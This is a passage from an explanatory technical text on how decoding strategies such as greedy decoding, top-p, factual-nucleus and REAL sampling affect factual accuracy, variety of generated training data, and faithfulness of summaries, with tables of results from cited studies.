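Correcting the ranking requires a change to the model. One cause may be that training programs cut articles into pieces, which can separate a sentence beginning "He previously served as a U.S. senator" from the name it refers to. Lee and colleagues therefore put the title of the Wikipedia article in front of every sentence and trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the result. They also tried training the model only on the later half of each sentence, where the specific facts tend to appear. The table gives results for true prompts with top-p at 0.9.

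| Further training | Entity error | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary Wikipedia text | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| With article titles | 34.4% | 4.2% |
| With article titles, later half of each sentence only | 31.6% | 7.6% |

Further training on Wikipedia made no difference by itself, even though Wikipedia was also the reference for the test. When the training also included titles and the second change, entity error fell by 21 points, compared with 12.5 points when the original model switched to greedy decoding. The retrained model under top-p made fewer entity errors than the original under greedy decoding (31.6% against 39.9%), but Wikipedia supported fewer of its sentences (7.6% against 12.9%).

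### Less randomness as the sentence goes on

Lee and colleagues concluded that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at the beginning. Many first words can open a true sentence, but fewer words will keep it true as it continues. "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister" becomes false only at "a Lutheran minister". In the San Francisco sample, greedy decoding correctly dated the founding of the Presidio, the Spanish fort, to 1776, while top-p gave 12 January 1777. Delayed beam search, which draws only the opening of each sentence at random, is based on a similar idea.

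Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, is top-p with a value of $p$ that shrinks from token to token. For the $t$-th token of a sentence,

$$p_t = \max\left(\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the starting value of $p_t$, $\lambda$ is the decay factor and $\omega$ is the lower bound. After each full stop, $t$ goes back to 1, so $p_t$ returns to $p$.

Take $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$. The first three values are

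$$p_1 = 0.9, \qquad p_2 = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81, \qquad p_3 = 0.9 \times 0.9^2 = 0.729.$$

Suppose that at each step the model gives its four leading candidates probabilities of 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. The first three add up to 0.92, so all three are available for the first and second tokens. At the third token, the third candidate drops out because the first two add up to 0.77, which exceeds the threshold of 0.729. By the seventh token $p_t$ has fallen to 0.478, so only the top candidate remains, and with these probabilities the method is the same as greedy decoding for the rest of the sentence. The floor applies from the twelfth token, but it affects the choice only when no candidate has a probability of at least 0.3.

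With $\lambda = 0.5$ the decay is much faster. The values are 0.9, 0.45 and then the floor of 0.3, because the calculated third value, 0.225, is below it. Sampling therefore affects little more than the first word.

The next table shows what each part of the formula contributed when the 1.3-billion-parameter model, before any further training, continued true prompts. Variety is the share of four-token sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt. Greedy decoding produces the same text ten times, so its variety can't exceed 0.10.

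| Strategy | Entity error | Entailment | Loops | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Decay only, λ = 0.9 | 41.1% | 10.8% | 30.7% | 0.43 |
| Decay and reset, λ = 0.9 | 41.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 0.52 |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.3, λ = 0.9 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.7, λ = 0.9 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.78 |
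| Decay, reset and floor of 0.2, λ = 0.5 | 39.3% | 12.8% | 16.1% | 0.38 |

The decay alone brought accuracy close to that of greedy decoding, but the loops also returned. Without a reset, $p_t$ falls below 0.01 by the 44th token, and decoding is practically greedy for the rest of the passage. Resetting $p_t$ at each sentence cut the loops by two thirds with almost no loss of accuracy. A high floor on $p_t$ restored variety but lost much of the gain in accuracy.

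With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a floor of 0.2, factual-nucleus sampling roughly matched greedy decoding on both measures and produced half as many loops. Its entity error was 0.6 points lower on true prompts and 0.2 points higher on false ones.

Lowering $p$ throughout would also make top-p more accurate, so Lee and colleagues tested whether factual-nucleus sampling helps only by reducing randomness overall. They ran ordinary top-p with $p$ from 0.9 down to 0.3. At the same entity error, factual-nucleus sampling gave more varied and less repetitive text, which supports the idea that it matters where the random choices occur.

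However, a token's position in the sentence is only a rough guide to how much randomness is safe. In "In 1961, Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", the date is the second token, where the formula still allows a lot of randomness. Chang and colleagues point out that the assumption behind the formula may fail in some languages and in computer code. In their tests, factual-nucleus sampling beat ordinary top-p only at settings that produced less varied text.

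### REAL sampling

A better method would narrow the choice wherever a specific fact is due, early or late in the sentence. The model's own uncertainty seems an obvious guide. A standard measure of it is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v),$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. But high entropy has two possible causes. A model may spread its probability over many names because it does not know who wrote a film, or over many words because a new sentence could start in many ways. Random choice is likely to cause an error in the first case and is harmless in the second.

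Chang and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing models of different sizes. A larger model is more likely to have learned the screenwriter's name, so its entropy at that point should be lower. The next sentence could begin in many ways however much the model has learned, so the entropy there should stay high. They measured the entropy of seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at each position in a sample of Wikipedia and web text. They then trained a small model to predict, from the preceding words, how entropy falls with size and where it would level off for an infinitely large model.

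If $H_N$ is the predicted entropy of the model in use and $H_\infty$ is the level for an infinitely large one, REAL sampling sets the value of $p$ for the next token to

$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{H_N - H_\infty}{\tau}\right).$$

The setting $\tau$ controls the overall amount of randomness. Suppose $\tau = 2$ and the predicted entropy is 2.0 both before the screenwriter's name and at the start of a sentence. Before the name, the predicted limit is 0.5, which gives $p = e^{-0.75} \approx 0.47$. At the start of the sentence, the limit is 1.9, which gives $p = e^{-0.05} \approx 0.95$. The method therefore narrows the choice much more before the name, even though the uncertainty is the same in both places.

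The small model has 70 million parameters, too few to store how many people wrote each film, but it can learn that a name usually follows certain words and that a larger model would predict that name with more certainty. In one published example, it predicted a high risk of error at "New", the first word of a longer name. Running it at every step added only about 11% to the generation time, even in a simple implementation.

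Chang and colleagues also prove that, with $\tau = 1$, the method excludes every false candidate. The proof assumes that the entropy estimates are exact and that the model ranks all the true candidates above the false ones, with their probabilities in the right proportions. Real models often fail the second condition. If the model ranks Gayle Forman first, no value of $p$ will remove her name. They also acknowledge that limited training data could keep even an infinitely large model from learning the ideal probabilities.

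They tested the method with Pythia 6.9B on FactualityPrompts, choosing settings that gave similar variety.

| Strategy | Entity error | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p at 0.6 | 40.2% | 7.9% |
| REAL sampling | 38.9% | 9.4% |
| Contrastive decoding | 40.0% | 9.4% |
| REAL with contrastive decoding | 38.5% | 11.4% |

Contrastive decoding compares the large model with a small one and favours tokens that the large model rates as much more likely than the small one does. The idea is that these tokens reflect what the large model has learned and the small one hasn't.

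The gains over top-p are modest. When people compared continuations of 100 true prompts, they rated REAL sampling more factual than top-p in 26% of judgements and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. For REAL with contrastive decoding, the figures were 35.5% and 21.5%, a statistically significant difference. The small model, though trained on Pythia, also improved the accuracy of two other model families, OPT and OpenLLaMA2.

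### More factual than greedy decoding

Lee and colleagues explain greedy decoding's lead by arguing that choosing the most probable word makes the fullest use of what the model has learned. Randomness doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. With some settings, Chang and colleagues found slightly fewer entity errors with REAL sampling than with greedy decoding. Combined with contrastive decoding, REAL sampling was also more factual on a score that merges the two measures, and the text was still more varied than with top-p at 0.5.

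This result is compatible with the three-candidate example because that example had a fixed question. No random rule could beat greedy decoding there if the top-ranked answer was the one most often right. In open-ended text, the model also generates the subject, and the most probable subject need not be the one it is most accurate about.

Suppose a model is continuing a biography. It opens the next sentence with "She was born in" with probability 0.55 and with "She won" with probability 0.45. If it then completes the sentence greedily, it gets the birthplace right 50% of the time and the prize right 90% of the time. Greedy decoding always writes about the birthplace, so half of its sentences are true. A rule that draws the opening at random and completes the sentence greedily is right more often:

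$$0.55 \times 0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.90 = 0.68.$$

Each individual fact gets the best available answer in both cases. The random rule does better only because it sometimes picks an easier subject. If the two success rates were swapped, greedy decoding would be right 90% of the time and the random rule 72%. This second situation is probably more common, because models tend to give well-known facts a high probability. It would also help explain why greedy decoding did so well against ordinary top-p.

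The result with contrastive decoding needs a different explanation, because that method changes the ranking of the tokens. Its success shows that the original ranking could be improved, but it does not show that randomness helped. A fairer test of randomness would compare REAL sampling with greedy decoding on the same adjusted scores.

### Greedy-nucleus sampling on a chat model

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler combination on Llama 2-Chat 7B, an instruction-tuned model. Its greedy-nucleus sampling takes the top token when the entropy is at or below a threshold and uses top-p otherwise. Unlike REAL sampling, it keeps the randomness where the model is least certain, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. When the model gives several screenwriters similar probabilities, it picks one of them at random.

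The test used 1,000 questions, about 200 from each of five fields. GPT-4 split each answer into statements and judged whether each was true. The table shows the average share of false statements in an answer. Top-p sampling used p = 0.5.

| Field | Greedy decoding | Top-p | Greedy-nucleus | Factual-nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 26.69% | 34.48% | 25.75% | 29.14% |
| Finance | 24.59% | 21.25% | 25.45% | 24.52% |
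| Science | 14.05% | 13.13% | 14.25% | 11.25% |
| Education | 27.74% | 25.47% | 28.76% | 26.55% |
| General knowledge | 33.15% | 30.70% | 36.16% | 32.17% |

Top-p had the lowest share of false statements in finance, education and general knowledge but was much worse in biomedicine. Greedy decoding did not have the lowest share in any field. With about 200 questions per field, differences of two or three points may well be due to chance. Li and colleagues also give a second figure for top-p in science, 15.13%, which would make it worse than greedy decoding there. For ChatGPT, the two rules were within two points of each other in every field, and neither was consistently better.

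Greedy-nucleus sampling always stayed within about three points of greedy decoding, even where top-p sampling differed from greedy decoding by eight points. Its threshold was probably high enough to make most of its choices greedy. Li and colleagues note that both combined methods are sensitive to such settings.

The choice of questions may have reduced greedy decoding's usual advantage. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each candidate question three times and kept only the questions whose answers differed substantially. When a model's answers vary that much, its first choice is often only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so always taking it helps little.

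## Generated training examples and general statements: variety against correctness

Variety matters more in text generated to train another model than in an answer for a human reader. A model learns little more from a hundred correct but nearly identical examples than from one, and a false example among many true ones may do little harm.

### Labelled examples from GPT-2

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ZEROGEN*, had the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 write labelled examples and then trained much smaller models on them. They chose each label first and had GPT-2 write text to match it. For a positive film review, the prompt was "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" followed by an opening quotation mark, and the text GPT-2 wrote before the closing mark became the review. For question answering, software picked a named entity in a passage as the answer, and GPT-2 wrote a question for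 it. In the third task, question–sentence inference, the trained model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

Ye and colleagues measured correctness by training a larger model on human-labelled data and counting how often its output matched the intended label or answer. They measured similarity by comparing each of 1,000 examples with the other 999 and scoring the overlap in wording from 0 to 1.

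| Task and measure | Human data | Greedy decoding | Top-k, k = 5 | Top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, correct | 92.42% | 99.67% | 94.46% | 82.53% |
| Film reviews, similarity | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Question answering, correct | 95.37% | 31.07% | 18.74% | 13.30% |
| Question answering, similarity | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Question–sentence inference, correct | 92.96% | 83.18% | 74.03% | 63.37% |
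| Question–sentence inference, similarity | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Of the three strategies, greedy decoding gave the most correct text on every task, and top-p gave the most varied. The greedy film reviews scored higher than the human ones, probably because they were blunter. People often mix praise with complaint, which makes the label harder to recover. Greedy decoding always produces the same review from the same prompt, so variety has to come from the prompts. In one version, GPT-2 first invented a film title, which was then included in the prompt for the review.

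Four experts checked 100 reviews per strategy. They found the label and topic right in 91% of the greedy reviews and 81% of the top-p ones, but rated the greedy reviews the least natural.

Ye and colleagues suggest that question answering suffered most because a generated question has to fit both the passage and the chosen answer, while a review only has to fit its label.

The next table shows how well the trained models did on real test data. DistilBERT is a 66-million-parameter model already trained on ordinary text, and the LSTM is an older kind of network with about seven million parameters. The question-answering figures are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

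| Trained model and task | Greedy data | Top-k data, k = 5 | Top-p data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 74.40% | 79.50% | 83.40% |
| DistilBERT, question answering | 24.19% | 25.68% | 23.93% |
| DistilBERT, question–sentence inference | 63.59% | 71.83% | 70.55% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 54.70% | 57.30% | 71.80% |
| LSTM, question answering | 10.76% | 13.22% | 8.83% |
| LSTM, question–sentence inference | 53.14% | 54.68% | 51.16% |

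On film reviews, training on top-p data gave higher scores than training on greedy data, by nine points with DistilBERT and 17 with the LSTM, although about one in six of the top-p labels was apparently wrong. On question answering, greedy and top-p data gave almost equally poor scores with DistilBERT, which scored 76.28% when trained on human-written questions. Top-k sampling with a list of five, which falls between greedy decoding and top-p sampling in both correctness and similarity, gave the best results on the two harder tasks.

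### Why the most correct examples need not teach best

A classifier can learn that "tedious" is a bad sign only if the word appears in its training reviews. Suppose it appears in 100 sampled reviews of bad films, and 17 of them have the wrong label. The other 83 outweigh them, so the classifier still learns that the word is a bad sign. If the greedy reviews use only "terrible" to describe bad films, the classifier has no examples of "tedious" and has to guess what it indicates, however accurate the labels are.

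This works only when the errors are scattered. If GPT-2 mislabeled most reviews containing "slow", generating more of them would make the classifier worse. It also works less well as errors become more common. In question answering, only 13% of top-p examples passed the check, compared with 31% of greedy ones, and the extra variety only made up for the lower pass rate.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which training on varied but incorrect responses gave better results than training on correct responses from ordinary repeated sampling. To produce the varied responses, a model generates several different approaches to a problem, then writes a full response following each one. The paper's explanation is that ordinary sampling mostly reinforces the approaches the model already prefers. A response with a wrong final answer may also still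 contain mostly sound steps.

### Sampling the inputs and decoding the outputs greedily

A training example usually consists of a task and its answer. Many different tasks will do, but each needs a correct answer, so it makes sense to decode the two parts differently. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) did this in *Unnatural Instructions* with an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They showed the model three tasks and had it write a fourth, consisting of an instruction, an input and any limits on the form of the answer. They sampled this task with top-p at 0.99, which is close to unrestricted sampling. They then gave the model its own task and decoded the answer greedily.

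Honovich and colleagues used only fifteen human-written tasks, three per prompt, to produce 68,478 examples with a model. A filter removed incomplete tasks, duplicates and tasks that the model had copied from the prompt. The tasks include correcting muffin recipes and writing limericks. In a random sample of 200 examples, the researchers found 117 distinct kinds of task.

They also checked the same 200 examples for correctness:

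| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 113 |
| Instruction made no sense | 9 |
| Input did not fit the instruction | 35 |
| Wrong output | 43 |

The sampled parts accounted for 44 faulty examples and the greedy part for 43. Greedy decoding may have been the better choice for the outputs, but it was correct on only 113 of the 156 sound tasks (72%).

To test the division of labour, Honovich and colleagues generated 2,000 examples in two steps and another 2,000 in a single sampled step, then trained an 11-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the two-step data scored 46.9 for overlap with reference answers, and the one trained on the one-step data scored 45.2. They suspect that randomness in the one-step outputs caused the difference. But the one-step prompt also differed, because it had to include sample outputs. A cleaner test would have kept both steps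 and changed only how the generating model decoded the answers.

Greedy decoding worked much worse with the original GPT-3, a base model. The trained model scored 44.2 when GPT-3 wrote the tasks and its instruction-tuned version wrote the answers, but only 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote both. GPT-3 often began with the right answer but then repeated itself or drifted off the subject instead of stopping.

The main dataset was useful despite its flawed examples. A model trained on 64,000 examples from it scored 42.0 on LMentry, a test of basic language skills, against 34.6 for the same model trained on 64,000 examples made by people. It scored slightly lower on a test drawn from the human-made dataset, 51.9 against 54.0. Some of the examples marked as wrong were also informative. One task was supposed to include a list of countries and capitals but included only a clue about a city on two continents.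 The model answered Istanbul, which fits the clue but is not a capital.

### General statements and their exceptions

Honovich and colleagues marked the output "False" as wrong for the statement that Santa Claus lives at the North Pole. It is wrong only if the statement is read as being about the legend rather than the real world.

General statements can be hard to judge even when nobody disputes the facts. "A board game has at least two players" sounds true, but some board games are designed for one. Linguists call such statements generics. Most people accept the generic "birds can fly" even though penguins can't, so a single counterexample does not make a generic false, although it would make "all birds can fly" false.

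Counting cases is not enough to decide whether a general statement is true. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true although only adult females do, and "Books are paperbacks" sounds false even if most books are. General statements can also be harder to look up than specific facts. An encyclopedia can confirm a date of birth, but it may describe board games for one player and for four without stating a general rule about the number of players.

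In practice, researchers ask people whether generated statements are true. In *I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), three crowd workers labeled each statement as true, false, garbled or "don't know", and at least two of the three agreed 92.5% of the time. This measure of agreement is lenient. If the workers had used only "true" and "false", at least two would always have agreed, and if they had chosen among all four labels at random, at least two would have agreed 62.5% of the time. Some of the 7.5% without a majority may well be statements whose truth depends on how many exceptions one allows.

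### Probable statements and true ones

Bhagavatula and colleagues wanted the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to write generics, or general statements, about 39,000 everyday concepts and goals. On its own, the model tended to repeat its subject or begin a story. For example, it continued "Board games can be" with "placed in one of three categories: Board Games".

They replaced ordinary decoding with NeuroLogic, a form of beam search that looks for probable text while meeting a set of conditions. For a prompt $x$, it searches approximately for the continuation

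$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{c} \bigl(1 - c(y)\bigr),$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the text meets condition $c$ and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each failure. The conditions allowed at most one function word, such as "in" or "of", and no connecting words, such as "although". They also ruled out repeating the concept or the phrase that followed it in the prompt. This kept the statements short and stopped the model from copying its subject.

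None of these conditions requires a statement to be true. After "A bicycle has", the continuation "an engine" would satisfy all of them. People judged only 45% of the statements to be true. The rest included false generalisations like those about cancer and red meat, which greedy decoding had produced from a false prompt.

Bhagavatula and colleagues therefore added a critic, a separate model that predicts whether a statement is a valid generic. They trained it on about 12,000 generated statements that crowd workers had labelled. They then trained GPT-2 further on the statements the critic accepted, and repeated the process.

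| Source of the statements | Judged true |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 with the constrained decoder, no critic | 45% |
| After one round of further training, no critic | 58% |
| After two rounds, no critic | 62% |
| I2D2 with the critic | over 90% |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned, no critic | 82% |
| GenericsKB, a collection taken from existing texts | 76% |

The critic made more difference than the further training. If 62 of every 100 statements are true, a critic that rejects none of the true ones must remove at least 32 of the 38 false ones to bring the share above 90%. A real critic also rejects some true statements, and a stricter one gives higher accuracy but a smaller collection.

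The model's own probabilities were worse than the critic at separating true statements from false ones. Bhagavatula and colleagues ranked statements by how likely they were to be valid and scored each ranking on how well it placed true statements ahead of false ones. The critic's ranking scored 0.92, while a ranking by GPT-3's perplexity scored 0.82 and one by GPT-2's perplexity did worst. A decoder that searches for probable text relies on much the same signal as perplexity, so it is likely to let many false generalisations through.

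Bhagavatula and colleagues did not try greedy decoding or top-p sampling on the same prompts, so the 45% does not show whether searching for probable text helped or hurt. They also collected the critic's training labels in the same way as the final judgements, so if most crowd workers believe a myth, the critic learns to accept it and the evaluation counts it as true.

Bhagavatula and colleagues estimated that the collection, after filtering, still had at least three times as many distinct statements per concept as GenericsKB. They used a method that ecologists use to count animals, which involves taking two samples and checking how much of the second was already in the first.

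### Greedy decoding and temperature in newer training data

Models newer than GPT-2 and GPT-3 can stay accurate with much more randomness. In *CoT-Factory* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), greedy decoding produced the worst training data by a wide margin. The researchers had records of what AI agents did on a computer but not of their reasoning, so they trained a model to write the missing reasoning for each step. They allowed it up to eight attempts to pass an automatic check of logic and facts. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on the results and tested it three times on each of 50 command-line tasks.

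| Temperature when writing the reasoning | Steps that passed within eight attempts | Tasks the trained model completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 67.3% | 18.7% |
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 31.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 32.7% |
| 0.7 | 99.2% | 36.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 38.0% |

Greedy decoding did worse partly because it gains nothing from retries. If its first attempt fails, the next seven produce the same text, so nearly a third of the steps were left without usable reasoning. But it was also less correct on a single attempt. At a temperature of 1, 89.4% of steps passed the first time, while with greedy decoding at most 67.3% did, since that was its total after eight attempts. Loops may be one reason, because the check rejects repetitive text.

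At temperatures above zero, the pass rate barely changed, but the trained model's results kept improving as the temperature rose. Zhu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to a wider range of valid reasoning. The gain from 0.3 to 1.0 was ten more completed runs out of 150, so its exact size is uncertain. The pass rate after eight attempts also hides differences in correctness, because a method that fails half the time still passes at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time.

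Higher temperatures also helped in mathematics, with one exception. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to generate solutions and trained a four-billion-parameter model on them. They tested the smaller model on problems from two years of an American mathematics competition.

| Training solutions | 2024 problems | 2025 problems |
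|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at temperature 0.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| 50,000 at temperature 1.0 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| 100,000 at temperature 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| 50,000 at 0.6, then 50,000 at 1.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |

When a different model wrote the solutions, the higher temperature raised the 2024 score by 3.9 points but lowered the 2025 score by 1.1. Yan and colleagues found that the low-temperature solutions were easier to learn from because they followed more consistent patterns. This would explain why starting with them and adding the more varied solutions later worked best. The order seems to matter as well as the amount, since 100,000 solutions at a temperature of 1 did worse than the mixture.

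Randomness helps only up to a point. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), continuations written at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6 stayed close to the prompt. Those at 0.6 and 0.9 were closest in meaning to what people had written, and those at 1.2 were less similar.

Temperature may also matter less than the choice of model. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) generated training data with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 in *BARE*. The lowest temperature gave the best results on medical questions and code, and the worst on general questions. Two of the three tests had only 100 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

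In their own method, BARE, a base model drafts each example and an instruction-tuned model corrects it, so the work is divided between models rather than decoding strategies. The drafts were usually more varied than an instruction-tuned model's, even when the base model used a lower temperature, though on one coding task it repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt. The table shows a small model's scores on school mathematics after training on 1,000 generated problems. Without this training, it scored 21.8%.

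| Who drafted the problems | Who corrected them | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | nobody | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Correction improved the problems drafted by either model without making them noticeably more alike. With either corrector, drafts from the base model led to results four or five points higher than drafts from the instruction-tuned model. The paper gives two conflicting figures for uncorrected problems from the instruction-tuned model, 17.8% and 22.4%, so it is unclear whether base drafts help without correction.

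### The trade-off in current models

Current models still have to trade variety against correctness when the decoding strategy is the only source of variety. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models and found that acceptable and unacceptable tokens are mixed together in the ranking. Suppose the four top-ranked tokens are good, good, bad and good, in that order. Keeping the top two misses a good token, and keeping all four includes the bad one. No cut-off keeps only the good tokens without missing any, whether the rule is top-k, top-p or any other that keeps the top of the ranking.

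To test this on real models, Banayeeanzade and colleagues took each candidate for the next token, completed the text greedily, and had another model judge whether the result was acceptable. They then worked out the best possible cut-off at each step. When they required 80% of the tokens kept to be acceptable, the cut-off still excluded most of the acceptable continuations. Larger models did only slightly better overall, and at the 80% level they did not improve steadily with size. The judgement covered grammar, sense and suitability for the prompt, so the experiment is about valid text in general, not specifically about true statements.

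The losses multiply over a long text. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the acceptable continuations at each of ten steps, only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the acceptable ten-step sequences remain possible. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem, because much of the added probability goes to bad tokens far down the ranking. Even a recent model can have very little variety in its answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

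Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured how much variety each strategy loses. They gave models the first few tokens of passages from their own training data and compared the next few tokens the models generated with the originals. For OLMo, the score, which can be read as an effective number of distinct continuations, was 339 for the training text, 297 for unrestricted sampling, 287 for top-p and 219 for greedy decoding. The order was the same for Pythia and GPT-Neo.

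Changing how a model is trained can increase variety, but it sometimes lowers quality. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) tested a training objective that rewards a model for covering more of the possible outputs. When a one-billion-parameter model wrote programs for mathematics problems, the objective raised its coverage score from 36.6 to 43.3 but lowered its quality score from 42.0 to 29.8. On stories, both scores rose slightly.

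Another way to avoid the trade-off is to put the randomness in the prompt, as the invented film titles did for GPT-2. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) takes its randomness from outside the model and relies on the model's ability to follow instructions. In creative writing with gpt-oss-120b, its score for variety among acceptable responses was 9.44 at a temperature of 1 and 9.20 with greedy decoding. When the model was instead asked for a list of different responses, switching to greedy decoding lowered the score from 1.93 to 0.06, because the lists often became nonsense. The score counts only responses that pass a quality check, but it does not measure whether they are factually correct.

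Filtering, the other common remedy, also trades variety against correctness. In *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated eight explanations by sampling and one by greedy decoding for each biology question. The filter used the model's own uncertainty, rather than a critic trained on human labels, to keep the most certain 10% of explanations for each type of answer. A stricter filter left too few examples of the rarer answers, and a looser one let in faulty explanations.

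## Summarising a given text: when copying makes the output more reliable

Copying the prompt gave the wrong answer in the invented-language test, but copying can make a summary more reliable, because a summary should keep to its source and a sentence copied from the source rarely contradicts it. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared greedy decoding, beam search and top-p sampling for summarisation. The study measured whether the summaries were faithful to the article, not whether they were true.

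### Three strategies on news articles

Wan and colleagues used two collections of English news articles, each with more than 11,000 test articles. In CNN/DM, from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the reference summaries are bullet points. In XSum, from the BBC, the reference summary is the article's opening sentence, and the model reads only the rest. The opening sentence may include a name or place that appears nowhere else in the article. More than 70% of XSum's reference summaries contain something the remaining text does not support, so a model trained on them learns to add unsupported details.

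The main model was BART, which has 406 million parameters and had already been trained on each collection. Beam search kept ten partial texts, and top-p used 0.9. Four automatic measures compared each summary with its article:

- BS-Fact measures how close the summary's words are in meaning to the article's.
- FactCC is a classifier that labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with the article.
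- DAE checks the grammatical relations between words, such as who did what, and reports the share of sentences with an unsupported one. Lower is better.
- QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers found in the two texts.

Three people also rated one sentence from each of 200 summaries per strategy and collection. The last column gives the share of these sentences in which the majority found no error.

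| Collection and strategy | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval | No error, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, greedy | 93.15 | 69.61 | 8.15 | 59.13 | 92.5% |
| CNN/DM, top-p | 91.76 | 54.05 | 21.61 | 56.43 | 81.5% |
| CNN/DM, beam search | 94.20 | 84.23 | 3.30 | 60.03 | 98.0% |
| XSum, greedy | 89.28 | 23.53 | 65.35 | 36.51 | 45.0% |
| XSum, top-p | 88.62 | 21.04 | 76.20 | 34.98 | 32.0% |
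| XSum, beam search | 89.45 | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 | 43.5% |

Top-p was the least faithful strategy on every measure. Human raters scored it 11 points below greedy decoding on CNN/DM and 13 points below on XSum, differences too large to attribute to chance. Beam search clearly beat greedy decoding on CNN/DM, but on XSum the two differed by only 1.5 points, or three summaries.

BART's top-p figures on XSum have a problem. Its DAE error rate was 76.07 at $p = 0.1$ and 76.20 at $p = 0.9$, but top-p at 0.1 is almost the same as greedy decoding, so the first figure should be close to the greedy 65.35. The value of $p$ probably had no effect in these runs, in which case the human rating of 32% would also be unreliable as a measure of top-p at 0.9. The ranking of the strategies still holds, because a second model, PEGASUS, showed the expected pattern. Its error rate on XSum was 68.33 with both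 greedy decoding and top-p at 0.1, and 76.23 with top-p at 0.9.

The value of $p$ also helps explain why these results differ from those of the Wikipedia experiment, in which people judged greedy decoding and a nearly greedy sampler about equally accurate. On CNN/DM, BART's DAE error rate at $p = 0.3$ was 8.40, almost the same as under greedy decoding, and most of the increase came between $p = 0.7$ and $p = 0.9$.

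### How a random draw adds a detail

Suppose an article reports that a fire injured three people. After "The fire injured", the model gives "three" a probability of 0.80, "four" 0.08, "two" 0.06 and all other tokens 0.06 together. Greedy decoding writes "three". Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three candidates and writes a wrong number with probability

$$\frac{0.08 + 0.06}{0.94} \approx 0.15.$$

The article makes "three" by far the most likely number, but "four" and "two" also fit the grammar and appear in many similar reports in the training text. If a summary contains five such details, each with an 85% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.85^5$, or about 56%.

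Greedy decoding makes such errors only when the wrong token ranks first. Wan and colleagues give an example of a summary in which "World" is more probable than "British", although only "British" leads to a faithful sentence. This must happen often on XSum, because people found a major error in 43% of the greedy summaries.

### Measuring how much a summary copies

A summary can score well on faithfulness simply by lifting sentences from the article. Researchers therefore also measure copying, usually by finding every run of words that the summary shares with its source. In the notation of Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, if $|A|$ is the number of words in the output and $|f|$ the length of a copied run, then

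$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|^2.$$

Coverage is the share of a summary's words that come from the source, and density gives extra weight to long copied runs. A ten-word summary that copies eight words in a row has a coverage of 0.8 and a density of 6.4. If it takes the same eight words from eight different places, coverage is still 0.8 but density falls to 0.8.

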